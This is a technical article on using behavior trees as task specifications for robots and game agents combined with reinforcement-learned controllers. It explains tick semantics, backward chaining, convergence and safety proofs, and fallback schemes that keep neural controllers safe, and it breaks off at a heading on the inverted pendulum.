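# Behavior trees as task specifications combined with reinforcement learning

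## How behavior trees work and where reinforcement learning enters

A behavior tree is a hierarchy of conditions and actions that determines which controller runs a robot or game character at each moment. Software evaluates the tree from the top many times a second, so the robot or character can respond almost at once when its surroundings change. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that train a controller by trial and error against a numerical reward. Engineers combine the two because a designer can write a task's parts and priorities into a tree but still needs controllers to move the robot's arm and wheels. Reinforcement learning can produce those controllers, but on its own it often struggles when the task is long, rewards are rare or exploration is dangerous. Researchers have proved that suitably built trees reach their goals or keep out of danger, but the proofs rest on assumptions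 about the controllers that a trained controller may not meet.

### Ticks, statuses and nodes

Each evaluation of the tree is called a tick. Colledanchise and Ögren (2017), in *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*, describe it as a signal that starts at the root at a fixed frequency and travels down to the leaves. Every node that receives a tick immediately returns one of three statuses to its parent: Success if it has achieved its goal, Failure if it cannot, and Running if it is still executing. A node executes only while it receives ticks, so an action stops when ticks no longer reach it, and the tree needs no other mechanism for interruption.

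The leaves of the tree are condition nodes and action nodes. A condition node tests the state and returns either Success or Failure. An action node runs a controller and returns Running until the action has finished or become impossible.

The inner nodes control which children receive ticks. A sequence node ticks its children from left to right, stops at the first one that returns Failure or Running, and returns that status to its parent. It returns Success only when every child does. A fallback node, which many game engines call a selector, works the same way except that it stops at the first child that returns Success or Running, and returns Failure only when every child does. Sequences therefore suit steps that depend on one another, while fallbacks suit alternative ways to reach the same result. A parallel node ticks all N of its children at once. It succeeds when at least M of them succeed,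 where the designer chooses M, and fails when N − M + 1 have failed, because M successes are then impossible.

Ögren and Sprague (2022), in *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems*, restate these rules as functions of the state x. A tree Tᵢ is a pair (uᵢ, rᵢ), in which uᵢ maps each state to a control action and rᵢ maps each state to a status. The status function splits the state space into a success region Sᵢ, a failure region Fᵢ and a running region Rᵢ. Put T₁ and T₂ in a sequence, and the combined tree T₀ uses the controller and status of T₂ wherever x lies in S₁, and those of T₁ everywhere else. It follows that

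S₀ = S₁ ∩ S₂, F₀ = F₁ ∪ (S₁ ∩ F₂), R₀ = R₁ ∪ (S₁ ∩ R₂).

For a fallback, success and failure trade places:

S₀ = S₁ ∪ (F₁ ∩ S₂), F₀ = F₁ ∩ F₂, R₀ = R₁ ∪ (F₁ ∩ R₂).

A condition is a tree whose running region is empty. Combining trees produces another pair of a controller and a status, so a subtree of forty nodes has the same interface as a single leaf. An engineer can swap a hand-written leaf for a neural network without changing the rest of the tree. But the interface doesn't show how the network behaves between status reports, which causes much of the trouble with learned parts.

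Some trees also use sequence and fallback nodes with memory, which skip children that have already finished. In their textbook, Colledanchise and Ögren recommend them only where no unexpected event can undo the finished work, as on a production line in a fixed and fully predictable workspace. Elsewhere, the tree is meant to keep rechecking, though they acknowledge that this takes computation and that some conditions are too demanding to test at every tick.

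Behavior trees came out of computer games. Iovino, Scukins and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*, trace them to work by Michael Mateas and Andrew Stern, whose version had success and failure but no Running status, and to a 2005 conference talk by Damian Isla on the shooter Halo 2. Isla (2005), in *Handling Complexity in the Halo 2 AI*, described a structure of about 50 behaviors. Its most common decision rule was a prioritized list, in which the first child that can run does so and higher-priority siblings can interrupt it on later ticks. This rule is close to today's fallback node. The game had to evaluate the structure at 30 Hz or more, and Isla warned against "dithering", the rapid flipping between two actions, a problem that has reappeared with learned controllers. Designers in both games and robotics wanted something easier to extend than the finite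 state machines they were using. The first robotics papers followed in 2012, one on drones and one on manipulation, and by April 2020 Iovino and colleagues counted 166 papers on behavior trees.

### A warehouse robot, tick by tick

A recent experiment provides an example with all the parts in place. Rietz, Kartašev and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees*, simulated a small mobile robot with an arm and a suction cup that collects boxes in a warehouse while a larger forklift drives around in it. The robot does not know how the forklift moves. Written out as text, with the upper children ticked first, a tree with the behavior they describe looks like this:

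```
Sequence
├─ Safe from forklift?
└─ Fallback
   ├─ Item placed?
   ├─ Sequence: Have item? → At goal? → Place
   ├─ Sequence: Have item? → Move to goal
   ├─ Sequence: Near item? → Grasp
   └─ Move to item
```

The steps of the job run from the bottom of the fallback to the top: move to the item, grasp it, move to the goal, place it. Robotics papers call this arrangement an implicit sequence. The tree first checks whether the job is finished, then checks the last step, then the step before that, so the robot does the latest step that its situation allows.

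Suppose the robot holds the box and is halfway to the goal. The root sequence ticks *Safe from forklift?*, receives Success and ticks the fallback. *Item placed?* returns Failure. In the next branch, *Have item?* succeeds but *At goal?* fails, so the branch fails without ticking *Place*. In the branch after that, *Have item?* succeeds again and *Move to goal* returns Running. The fallback passes Running up to the root without ticking *Grasp* or anything below it, and the Move controller drives the wheels for this time step.

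Then the box slips off the suction cup. At the next tick, *Safe from forklift?* succeeds and *Item placed?* fails as before, but *Have item?* now fails in both branches that contain it. The tick goes on to *Near item?*. If the box lies beside the robot, this condition succeeds and *Grasp* runs. If the box has slid away, it fails and *Move to item* runs. The tree has no separate recovery routine for dropped boxes, because the change in a single condition sends control to the right leaf.

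In the last case, the forklift comes close while the robot is carrying the box. *Safe from forklift?* returns Failure, so the root sequence also returns Failure without ticking any other node. The robot then makes an emergency stop, which is defined outside the tree. Ögren and Sprague let the user decide what happens when the root fails, such as a shutdown or an idle mode. If ticking resumes once the forklift has passed and the cup still holds the box, *Move to goal* continues from wherever the robot stands. Because the condition comes first in the sequence, the tree checks for the forklift before doing anything else at every tick, but whether the robot stops in time depends on the distance the condition requires and how fast the robot can brake.

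### Building a tree backward from its goal

Rietz and colleagues' tree is small enough to design by hand. For larger trees, *Towards Blended Reactive Planning and Acting using Behavior Trees* (Colledanchise, Almeida and Ögren, 2016) introduced an automatic method called backward chaining. Its input is a list of actions, each with preconditions (what must hold before the action can start) and postconditions (what the action brings about). The algorithm starts from a tree that contains only the goal conditions. Whenever the tree returns Failure, the algorithm replaces a failing condition with a small subtree whose root is a fallback. The fallback's first child is that same condition, and each other child is a sequence of an action's preconditions followed by the action.

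The textbook by Colledanchise and Ögren has an agent that should end up inside a house. The action *Go inside* has the precondition that the door is open, and *Open door* has the precondition that the door is unlocked. The first tree is the single condition *Inside house?*. It fails, and the algorithm expands it into a fallback of *Inside house?* and the sequence *Door open?* → *Go inside*. If the door is shut, this tree fails as well, at *Door open?*, and a second expansion gives:

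```
Fallback
├─ Inside house?
└─ Sequence
   ├─ Fallback
   │  ├─ Door open?
   │  └─ Sequence: Door unlocked? → Open door
   └─ Go inside
```

If the door is shut but unlocked, a tick now ends at *Open door*. If somebody else opens the door first, *Door open?* is true on the next tick, which goes directly to *Go inside*. If the wind slams the door shut, control returns to *Open door*. If the door is locked, the whole tree fails again, and the algorithm searches for an action that unlocks doors. An alternative, such as breaking a weak door with a crowbar, would be another child of the inner fallback.

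Colledanchise and colleagues tried the method on a robot that has to bring a cube to a goal region while a sphere sometimes blocks the way. The software ticks the tree every 0.1 seconds, so if the robot drops the cube, it goes back to pick it up without replanning. When the sphere blocks the path, the algorithm adds actions to push it aside, and the tree skips those actions if someone removes the sphere first. Expansions can conflict, as when a one-armed robot carrying one object needs to move another out of the way. The algorithm then gives the new subtree a higher priority so the robot clears the path before carrying the object.

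A backward-chained tree is also a specification in a fairly strict sense. It defines when each action should run and which condition the action should make true, but not how the action should do so. Kartašev, Salér and Ögren (2021), in *Improving the Performance of Backward Chained Behavior Trees that use Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a designer could therefore start with only the table of preconditions and postconditions and use reinforcement learning to learn every controller.

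### Four places for learning

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a leads from state s to state s′, and a reward for each step. Most versions add a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards the policy collects, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and training searches for a policy with the highest expected return. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps adds only about 0.37 to the return, which is one reason why learning is slow when the only reward comes at the end of a long task. The definition does not include subgoals or priorities, so the designer must convey these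 and any other requirements through the reward, limits on the policy's actions, or the situations in which it trains.

The most direct way to combine the two is to replace an action leaf's controller with a learned policy. Pereira and Engel (2015), in *A Framework for Constrained and Adaptive Behavior-Based Agents*, proposed a learning action node, for which an expert defines the states, actions and reward of a small learning problem, while the surrounding tree still controls when the node runs. The warehouse robot works in the same way. Its four action leaves use three trained policies because Move appears twice, once toward the item and once toward the goal. All three policies share the robot's observations (37 numbers for the arm joints, the suction cup, the forklift and the positions of box and goal) and its 6,250 possible actions, which combine wheel, arm and suction commands, but they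 have different rewards. Move is rewarded for getting closer to its destination and penalized for hitting walls or shelves. Grasp is rewarded for bringing the arm to the item and the item to the desired grasping position, and Place for bringing the box to its spot. Move's reward does not take into account the box in the suction cup, and Rietz and colleagues found that a robot whose policies had trained on such rewards alone lost hold of its item in 55% of test episodes.

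*Agents Play Thousands of 3D Video Games* (2025) puts neural networks in the task nodes of a tree and trains each on a narrow reward that often measures a single quantity. For example, a navigation network replaces a standard path-finding algorithm. Leaves can also be learned without reinforcement learning. *From Dialogue to Execution* (2026) gives each physical action of a real robot its own policy, trained by imitating demonstrations. Ögren and Sprague describe a more cautious variant, in which an engineer adds a learned subtree in front of the old ones and keeps those as fallbacks, and a more ambitious one, in which the engineer replaces whole subtrees one at a time from the bottom up.

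Conditions can also be learned. The robot may check *Have item?* with a pressure reading in the suction cup, but it has no such sensor for "the table is clear". Wake, Kanehira and colleagues (2025), in *VLM-driven Behavior Tree for Context-aware Task Planning*, write such conditions as free text and have a vision-language model, a network that takes both images and text, check them against camera images while the robot works. The robot in *From Dialogue to Execution* also uses a model to check the results of its actions. If the model judges that an action has not worked, the tree retries it, up to three attempts in all, and then calls the staff. These models come from general pretraining rather than from reinforcement learning on the task. While a poor grasping policy results in bad grasps, a wrong condition can trigger the wrong action even when the policies are good. For example, if *Have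 item?* falsely returns Success, a good Move policy takes an empty cup to the goal.

Reinforcement learning can also be used to choose among branches. A standard fallback tries its children in a fixed order, but the best order may depend on the situation. Pereira and Engel's learning composite node treats its children as the actions of a learning problem and picks among them. Other methods keep the fallback and sort its children by Q-value, the expected return from choosing an option in the current state and acting well afterward. Kartašev and colleagues describe an earlier method that turns these values into conditions, each true only when its own action has the highest Q-value, so that the learned choice appears in the tree as ordinary nodes. Ögren and Sprague call the order of preconditions the least explored of these options, although it can matter. For example, a robot that must fetch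 several items faces a small travelling-salesman problem. Reordering is harmless only where the order has no meaning, which is not the case in the warehouse tree, where the order of the branches sets the order of the job and the position of the forklift check sets its priority.

The remaining place to combine the two is the reward. A tree already contains tests for whether each step has succeeded, and a designer can reward the policy for passing them. Kartašev and colleagues do this for single leaves, giving a bonus when the leaf achieves its postcondition and a penalty when it breaks a condition that the rest of the tree still needs. Others compute the reward from the whole tree, which works even if the tree does not control anything.

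### Trees that control and trees that only specify

At every tick, the warehouse tree reads the current state and gives one leaf control of the robot. A temporal behavior tree instead evaluates a recorded run. Its leaves contain temporal logic formulas such as "eventually the robot has the item" or "always the robot is safe". *A Reward-Petri-Net Interpretation of Temporal Behavior Trees* (Schmeil, Waxenegger-Wilfing and Schirmer, 2026) describes such a tree as borrowing the inner nodes of ordinary behavior trees and replacing the leaves with properties to monitor. The output is a verdict on the run. In the version that *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (Krsmanović and Finkbeiner, 2026) uses for training, this verdict is a robustness score. Its sign indicates whether the run satisfied the specification, and its size indicates by how much. A separate policy chooses all the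 actions, and the score shapes its reward.

The same node names mean slightly different things in the two kinds of tree. In a specifying tree, a sequence holds if the run can be divided into a first part that satisfies the first child and a second part that satisfies the second. For example, a specification might combine the sequence "eventually have item, then eventually item placed" with "always safe". A run in which the robot picks up the box, drops it, picks it up again and places it satisfies the sequence, because the run can be divided just after the first pickup and the robot places the box in the second part. A controlling tree would have reacted to the drop at the next tick. The specifying tree is stricter in the forklift example, where one unsafe moment makes "always safe" false for the entire run, whatever the robot does later. The controlling tree fails during the unsafe ticks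 but can carry on afterward.

Some designs fall between trees that select controllers and temporal behavior trees used only as a reward. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks* (Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues, 2026) uses a tree that is ticked at every step, like a controlling one, but its leaves output a reward and a list of permitted actions, and a single policy acts. In one task, an agent must open a door. Away from the door, the tree permits only turning and moving forward; next to it, only turning and operating the door. The agent is rewarded for completing a subtask and penalized for undoing it. The tree never selects a controller, but it does rule out actions while its list applies, which a tree used only as a reward cannot do.

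## Convergence, safety and robustness of a tree

To prove that a controlling tree reaches its goal, researchers treat the tree and its surroundings as one dynamical system. The state x contains everything that affects the outcome, such as the robot's pose, the position of the box and the motion of the forklift. At each time step, the root supplies a control action u₀(x), and the state changes from x to f(x, u₀(x)), where f describes the physics. Some proofs use continuous time and replace the steps with a differential equation. In both cases, u₀ switches between the leaves' controllers depending on x, so any proof has to begin by working out which leaf controls which part of the state space.

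### Which leaf controls which states

Ögren and Sprague do this in two steps. A node's influence region Iᵢ is the set of states in which a change to that node could alter what the robot does. For the root this is the whole state space, and a leftmost child has the same influence region as its parent. For any other child, let b be the sibling immediately to its left. Then

Iᵢ = I_b ∩ S_b if the parent is a sequence,
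Iᵢ = I_b ∩ F_b if the parent is a fallback,

because a tick gets past b only in those states. The operating region is the part of the influence region in which the node itself returns Running:

Ωᵢ = Iᵢ ∩ Rᵢ.

In these states uᵢ controls the robot. The operating regions of a node's children don't overlap and together make up the node's operating region, so each state in which the root returns Running belongs to the operating region of exactly one leaf. The remaining states form the root's success region S₀ and failure region F₀.

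The textbook by Colledanchise and Ögren has an example small enough to compute by hand. A humanoid robot has to get home. Its state consists of the distance x₁ of its head from home, between 0 and 0.5 m, and the height x₂ of its head above the floor, between 0 and 0.55 m. The tree is a fallback with three leaves.

```
Fallback
├─ Walk home
├─ Sit to stand
└─ Lie down to sit up
```

*Walk home* succeeds when x₁ reaches 0. Elsewhere it fails if the head is below 0.48 m, since the robot must stand to walk, and otherwise it moves the head 0.1 m closer in each one-second step. *Sit to stand* succeeds at 0.48 m, fails below 0.3 m, and in between raises the head by 0.05 m per step. *Lie down to sit up* succeeds at 0.3 m, never fails, and raises the head by 0.03 m per step. The rules above then give:

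| Leaf | Influence region | Operating region |
|---|---|---|
| Walk home | all states | x₁ > 0 and x₂ ≥ 0.48 |
| Sit to stand | x₁ > 0 and x₂ < 0.48 | x₁ > 0 and 0.3 ≤ x₂ < 0.48 |
| Lie down to sit up | x₁ > 0 and x₂ < 0.3 | x₁ > 0 and x₂ < 0.3 |

These regions depend only on the statuses. If an engineer replaces the walking controller with a trained policy but keeps the status function, the table stays the same. Only the state's movement through the regions changes, and the proofs depend on that movement.

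### Finite-time success and robustness

Colledanchise and Ögren call a tree finite-time successful, with region of attraction R′ inside its running region, if a single time limit τ works for every starting state in R′: the state stays in R′ until some time τ′ ≤ τ, when it is in the success region S. The definition requires success only at τ′, which may depend on the starting state. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (Sprague and Ögren, 2023) uses a later version of the definition that also requires an invariant goal region inside S, which the state never leaves while the same controller runs. This version allows an empty region of attraction, so it can include a neural network about which nobody has proved anything.

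If T₁ and T₂ are finite-time successful, their fallback and sequence compositions are too, under certain conditions. For a fallback, S₂ must lie inside R₁′, and R₁′ must be all of T₁'s running region. The fallback then has time limit τ₁ + τ₂ and region of attraction R₁′ ∪ R₂′. In other words, T₂ must finish somewhere T₁ can take over, and T₁ must never return Running in a state from which it might not succeed. For a sequence, the condition is S₁ = R₂′ ∪ S₂. The states in which T₁ has succeeded must be exactly those from which T₂ can finish or has already finished, so T₂ cannot undo T₁'s work on the way. In the book's example of a robot that opens a front door and walks through it, this rules out bumping the door shut halfway. The fallback condition is usually easier to meet, which is one reason the book recommends implicit sequences.

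The humanoid's tree meets this condition twice. *Lie down to sit up* ends where *Sit to stand* can begin, and *Sit to stand* ends where *Walk home* can begin. The book adds their time limits of 10, 4 and 10 steps to get 24, but walking 0.5 m at 0.1 m per step takes only 5 steps, so a total limit of 19 would be enough.

*Walk home* alone works only if the robot is already standing, while the whole tree works from anywhere in the box of possible states. Colledanchise and Ögren, who analyze trees as hybrid control systems (systems that combine continuous motion with discrete switches), call this robustness, and by their definition a tree with a larger region of attraction is more robust. They state that they do not study disturbance rejection, and their result does not cover model errors or sensor noise. For example, if the height sensor reads 5 cm too high, *Walk home* starts when the head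 is actually at 0.43 m. The robot may then fall over, even though the calculated region of attraction is as large as before.

### Safe and safeguarding

A tree is safe with respect to an obstacle region O and a set of starting states I if no run that starts in I enters O. The obstacle region can be any set of states to avoid, such as those with an empty battery. A safe tree doesn't have to accomplish anything, so a robot that never moves may well be safe.

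A subtree that protects the robot from whatever the rest of the tree does needs a stronger property. It is safeguarding, for a step length d, if it is safe, if it is finite-time successful from the states in I where it has not yet succeeded, and if I contains every reachable state within distance d of its success region. (The book places I inside the running region, but its distance formula and its main example both include the success states, so I has to be allowed to contain them.)

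Colledanchise and Ögren prove that if T₁ is safeguarding and T₂ is any tree whose steps are all shorter than d, the sequence of T₁ and T₂ is safe. While T₁ runs, the state stays out of O because T₁ is safe. Once T₁ has succeeded, T₂ takes over, and its first step out of S₁ is too short to leave I, where T₁ takes control again.

In the example, T₁ keeps the battery from running out. The robot works at most 100 units of distance from its charger. When the charge falls to 20% or below, T₁ drives the robot back. Each step moves it one unit and uses 0.1% of the charge. If T₂ never moves the state by 5 or more in a single step, T₁ takes over with more than 15% left. The trip back uses at most 10%, so the robot arrives with more than 5%.

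T₂ can be anything here, even a network with random weights, so this is the most convenient of these results for learned parts. But the theorem requires limits on step length and distance. A policy that switches on a tool and drains 20% in one step could take the battery from 21% to 1%, enough for only a short trip. At 0.1% per unit, 15% of charge covers 150 units, so a robot that had wandered farther could run out on the way back. The theorem also does not guarantee that T₂ ever finishes its own work.

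### The general convergence theorem

For a tree of any shape, Ögren and Sprague ask whether the state moves through the operating regions in one direction. Number the N leaves in the order in which they should do their work, and for each leaf define the convergence set

Cᵢ = Ωᵢ ∪ Ωᵢ₊₁ ∪ … ∪ Ω_N ∪ S₀.

The set Cᵢ is the union of leaf i's operating region, all later operating regions and the overall success region S₀. If each Cᵢ is invariant under uᵢ, and the state never stays in any one operating region for longer than a fixed time τ, the theorem guarantees that every run starting in C₁ reaches S₀ within Nτ. If the tree is part of a larger one, each Cᵢ can be intersected with a set of states that the larger tree must preserve.

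The proof is a counting argument. The state must leave Ωᵢ within τ. Because it may not leave Cᵢ, it can move only to a region with a higher number or to S₀. The number of the active leaf therefore never goes down, and the state reaches S₀ after at most N such moves. In discrete time, a slightly weaker assumption than the theorem's is enough. Each step taken from Ωᵢ must end in Cᵢ, whatever uᵢ would do in regions where other leaves have control.

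Rietz and colleagues write the union over j > i, which would leave Ωᵢ out of its own convergence set. This must be a slip, since the original has j ≥ i, and both their worked example and their rule for labelling training data include Ωᵢ. Without Ωᵢ, the premise would cover only runs that start in later regions, so a controller could take the state from Ωᵢ straight back to Ωᵢ₋₁ without violating it.

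In the warehouse tree, the convergence set of *Move to goal* consists of its own region, the region of *Place* and overall success. The robot must not drop the box on the way to the goal, because that would return control to *Grasp* or *Move to item*. *Move to item* is the first leaf and has no earlier leaf's progress to undo, so its set includes all four regions. The set still excludes every state in which the forklift is too close, because the root fails there. If the forklift can approach faster than the robot can get away, no controller satisfies the premise from every starting state.

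In Ögren and Sprague's example of a fallback, a robot asks another agent to place an object if it cannot do so itself. The proof requires the robot's own placing subtree to keep failing while the robot waits for help. It can break if that subtree becomes available again, despite the apparent improvement, because control could switch back and forth between the two options if the subtree then failed once more.

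The need for invariance is easy to overlook. In 1994 Nils Nilsson described teleo-reactive programs, which are prioritized lists of conditions and actions that work much like a fallback. Nilsson held that such a program reaches its goal if every action eventually makes a higher condition true, some condition always holds, and sensing and execution are free of errors. Colledanchise and Ögren give a counterexample in which an action violates its own condition before it achieves the higher one, so a lower action takes over and the program may never reach its goal. In the warehouse, *Grasp* would do this if the arm pushed the box out of reach while approaching it. Colledanchise and Ögren therefore require that an action never violate its own condition before it achieves the higher one.

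### The result for backward-chained trees

Ögren had already proved a narrower theorem in 2020, for trees built by backward chaining. It states the requirements in terms of the conditions written in the tree, which are easier to check than sets of states. Kartašev and colleagues explain the theorem with a game agent that chases a cow for food. The action *Chase cow* should make its postcondition, *Close to cow*, true. It runs only while the agent is safe from fire and hostile characters and has a sword. These are its active constraint conditions, the conditions other than its own preconditions that must hold for it to run. The tree converges if every action achieves its postcondition in finite time without violating its active constraint conditions.

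The list is shorter than a list of everything the agent has achieved so far. The agent needed materials and a crafting table to make the sword, but once it has the sword it can lose both without harm. Ignoring a condition that is on the list can keep the agent from finishing its task. Suppose a fire burns between the agent and the cow, and the chasing policy takes no account of fires. The agent runs toward the cow, gets too close to the fire, retreats under *Escape from fire*, and starts the chase again from the same place. This can repeat forever, although both actions do what they are meant to do.

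According to Sprague and Ögren's 2023 restatement, the theorem holds only if the states that satisfy all of an action's preconditions in the table coincide with the action's region of attraction. A designer who writes a controller by hand can choose preconditions to fit it. With a trained policy, the preconditions usually come first, and experiments must establish whether the policy succeeds from every state that satisfies them.

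### Leaves that break the premises

All of this assumes that the state x is complete. If a leaf is a recurrent network, x must also include its internal memory, because otherwise the same x can lead to different actions. In continuous time, Ögren and Sprague also assume that the equations have exactly one solution, an assumption that can fail at the boundary between two operating regions. The remaining assumptions are about the leaves, and small changes to the humanoid robot show what happens when they don't hold.

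Suppose first that *Sit to stand* has a wrong status and reports Success at 0.45 m instead of 0.48 m. A robot that starts at 0.30 m rises to 0.45 m in three steps. *Walk home* still returns Failure there, but *Sit to stand* returns Success, so the fallback does too, and the robot stops half-risen and far from home. The conclusion of the convergence theorem still holds because the state has reached S₀, but S₀ now contains unwanted states. The book's own example has a milder case of the same fault. *Walk home* returns Success wherever x₁ is 0, whatever the height of the head, so it succeeds even when the robot is lying on the floor at home.

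Even if the leaf returns its statuses as designed, the robot can get stuck when nobody knows from which states the leaf works. A walking policy trained only within 0.3 m of home might freeze at 0.5 m while its status remains Running. The fallback then doesn't try anything else, and the robot stands there indefinitely. Having the leaf return Failure at that distance would not help in this tree. The tick would go on to *Sit to stand*, which succeeds because the robot is standing, and the root would report Success half a meter from home. The robot needs a second way to walk. Sprague and Ögren (2018), in *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees*, keep a conventional controller in reserve for such cases.

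A leaf can also make progress forever without finishing. A controller might halve the remaining distance at every step if its reward favored both getting closer and moving smoothly and gently. The distance then shrinks exponentially but never reaches 0, so the robot never leaves the operating region of *Walk home*. Colledanchise and Ögren prove that exponential stability implies finite-time success, provided the success region contains a small ball around the target. If *Walk home* accepts anything within 1 cm, the same policy succeeds in six steps.

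Learned leaves most readily break the invariance premise, because training a policy on its own subgoal does not reward it for preserving other subgoals. Suppose the policy moves the robot 0.1 m forward per step but lowers it by 0.1 m each time. Starting at x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.50, the robot moves forward, drops to 0.40 m, spends two steps under *Sit to stand* to get back to 0.50 m, and moves forward again. The state keeps falling back to an earlier operating region, so the 2022 theorem does not apply. But the robot still gains 0.1 m in each round and gets home after 13 steps instead of 5, so the theorem's premises are sufficient but not necessary for convergence.

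Sprague and Ögren's 2023 theorem covers cases like this one. They divide each operating region into three parts, which contain the states outside the leaf's region of attraction, those inside it and those in its goal region, and draw an arrow wherever the state might pass from one part to another. They assume nothing about the controller outside the region of attraction, so arrows lead from there to every neighboring part. They merge parts that lie on a common cycle into one group. If the state leaves every group that has an exit within a bounded time, and the only groups without an exit are goal regions, the state reaches a goal in bounded time. Their example is a robot that surveys a long path and returns to recharge whenever its battery falls below 20%. It runs the same leaves repeatedly but covers more of the path each round.

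The theorem assumes that each round makes progress, and the engineer has to establish this separately. If the humanoid also rocks backward by 0.05 m in each step of standing up, it goes from (0.5, 0.50) to (0.4, 0.40), then to (0.45, 0.45), and back to (0.5, 0.50), repeating these three steps forever. Its tree has the same leaves in the same order as the tree of the robot that got home in 13 steps, so an engineer cannot tell from the tree alone which of the two robots they have built.

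Occasional wrong transitions are less serious. Ögren and Sprague cite a result for trees in which each transition goes the right way with probability at least p. The expected number of transitions to the goal is at most N/pᴺ, where N is the number of leaves. For four leaves and p = 0.9, the bound is about 6.1, compared with 4 when nothing goes wrong. The bound assumes that attempts are independent, which suits a suction cup that loses its grip at random. But a trained policy often fails in the same way each time it meets the same situation, in which case retrying does not help.

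## Adding a neural controller without losing the guarantees

An engineer who has a controller with proven guarantees may still want a neural network that does the same job faster. Sprague and Ögren (2018) keep the proven controller as a backup and give a safety action priority over both. They prove that the resulting subtree keeps the system out of danger and brings it to the goal within a fixed time, whatever the network does.

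### Which controller runs when

The subtree has four leaves:

```
Sequence
├─ Safety action
├─ Fallback
│  ├─ Running cost too high?
│  └─ Neural controller
└─ Model-based controller
```

The safety action steers away from danger, such as the edge of a cliff. An engineer has derived the model-based controller from the equations of motion and proved that it works. The running cost is a number that grows during the task, such as elapsed time or energy used. Sprague and Ögren store it as an extra component of the state x so that a condition can test it.

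Let S₁ be the region in which the safety action returns Success, C the set of states in which the cost has reached a limit J, and G the goal region. If x lies outside S₁, the safety action keeps control and no later node receives a tick. If x lies in S₁ and the cost is still below J, the cost condition fails and the fallback ticks the network. Once the cost reaches J, the condition returns Success, the fallback does too, and the sequence moves on to the model-based controller. This controller also takes over when the network reaches G, so that it can hold the system there. The operating regions are therefore:

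| Leaf | Operating region |
|---|---|
| Safety action | outside S₁ |
| Neural controller | in S₁, but in neither C nor G |
| Model-based controller | in S₁, and in C or G |

The network can lose control to the safety action and regain it many times. Because of this loop, the convergence theorem that requires the state to move through the operating regions in only one direction does not apply. Sprague and Ögren use the cost limit to end the loop. In the traditional Simplex architecture, by contrast, a trusted backup stays in control permanently once it takes over, as Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture*.

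### The premises and the time bound

The theorem assumes, among other things, that the safety action returns Failure only in the unsafe region O, that the cost condition never returns Running, and that the two remaining leaves return Success in G and Running everywhere else. The network therefore can't return Success or Failure itself, because a test on the state determines whether it has reached the goal.

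The cost must also act as a deadline, meaning there is a time T such that, if the system has not reached G by then, its cost is at least J from T onward. In Sprague and Ögren's example, the cost grows at the rate α + (1 − α)u², where u is the control input and α lies between 0 and 1. For any positive α the rate is at least α, so a cost that starts at zero reaches J by time J/α. With α = 0 the cost grows only with control effort, so it would never reach J if the network output zero forever.

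The safety action must be safeguarding from every state outside O and bring the system into S₁ within a time τ_S. The model-based controller must be finite-time successful, with an invariant set B from which it reaches G within a time τ_M. The last premise connects the two controllers:

S₁ = G ∪ B.

If S₁ left out part of B, the safety action might keep pulling the system back from states that the model-based controller has to pass through to reach the goal. If S₁ included states outside B, the model-based controller might have to start in a state from which nobody has shown that it works.

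Under these premises, every run that starts outside O stays outside O and reaches G within

T + τ_S + τ_M.

The system stays safe because the safety action takes over whenever the state leaves S₁ and can return it from any state outside O. For convergence, suppose the system has not reached G by time T. The cost stays high from then on, so the network never runs again. If the state is outside S₁, the safety action brings it back within τ_S. The state is then in B, unless it is already in G, and the model-based controller has control. B is invariant and lies inside S₁, so the safety action does not interrupt again, and the system reaches G within τ_M.

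The published proof goes through each phase once and does not treat repeated rescues of the network separately. The bound still covers them because T includes the time spent under the safety action. However many rescues happen before T, only one still under way at T adds to the total. With T = 10, τ_S = 3 and τ_M = 20, the bound is 33. If an engineer stopped the clock during rescues, a network that needed a rescue after every half unit of its own running time would use up its budget in 20 runs, and the whole task could take 10 + 20 × 3 + 20 = 90. If the clock restarted after each rescue, the loop might never end. A robot that repeats its task does need a fresh budget for each attempt, but the clock must reset only when a new task starts, not after a rescue.

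### Two safety regions instead of one

Engineers rarely know B exactly, and Sprague and Ögren acknowledge that S₁ = G ∪ B can be hard to achieve and verify. Their next theorem replaces S₁ with a small region S₁′ inside G ∪ B and a large region S₁″ that contains G ∪ B. The large region normally applies. When the state leaves it, the safety action takes over and does not return Success until the state is in the small region, after which the large one applies again. A thermostat uses the same principle, called hysteresis, when it switches the heating on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C. With two regions, the engineer needs only an inner and an outer estimate of B. The gap between the regions also prevents rapid switching at the boundary, where a network that kept pushing outward could otherwise trade control with the safety action at every other tick.

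Sprague and Ögren state the same time bound for this version, but their proof misses a case. Suppose a model-based controller provably docks a robot from anywhere within 3 m of its charger, and the two safety regions extend to 2 m and 5 m. If the network has left the robot standing at 4 m when the deadline passes, the model-based controller takes over outside B, where it may stall. If it does, the safety action does not start because the robot is still within 5 m, so the robot stays at 4 m and the tree keeps returning Running.

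In an earlier version of the paper, Sprague and Ögren supply the missing premise. They require a model-based controller that starts in the large region but outside G ∪ B to leave the large region within a finite time. The safety action then moves the state into the small region, from which the model-based controller succeeds. If leaving takes at most τ_E, the bound becomes T + τ_E + τ_S + τ_M. Alternatively, an engineer could switch to the small region as soon as the deadline passes. The safety action would then ensure that the model-based controller always starts in the small region, which restores the original bound without the extra premise.

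In their 2023 paper on cycles, Sprague and Ögren prove a related result for a subtree inside a larger tree, and they arrange the parts differently:

```
Fallback
├─ Task done?
├─ Sequence: Time OK? → Risk OK? → Neural controller
├─ Sequence: Time OK? → Reduce risk
└─ Model-based controller
```

When *Time OK?* fails, it switches off both the network and the safety controller. The model-based controller then runs without interference or help from the safety controller, so it has to work from every state in which it might take over. *Risk OK?* must also fail early enough to keep the network from pushing the system into a part of the larger tree that the model-based controller could not have reached. For the warehouse robot's *Move to goal*, *Risk OK?* would have to fail before the box comes off the suction cup. A gradual loss of pressure might give enough warning, but a sudden knock against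 a shelf would not.

A timer provides hysteresis: the network regains control only after the risk has been acceptable for a set number of seconds. As printed, the discrete-time timer resets to zero one step after it fills, which would let the network run for only one step at a time. The timer should stay full while the risk remains acceptable.

### The inverted pendulum
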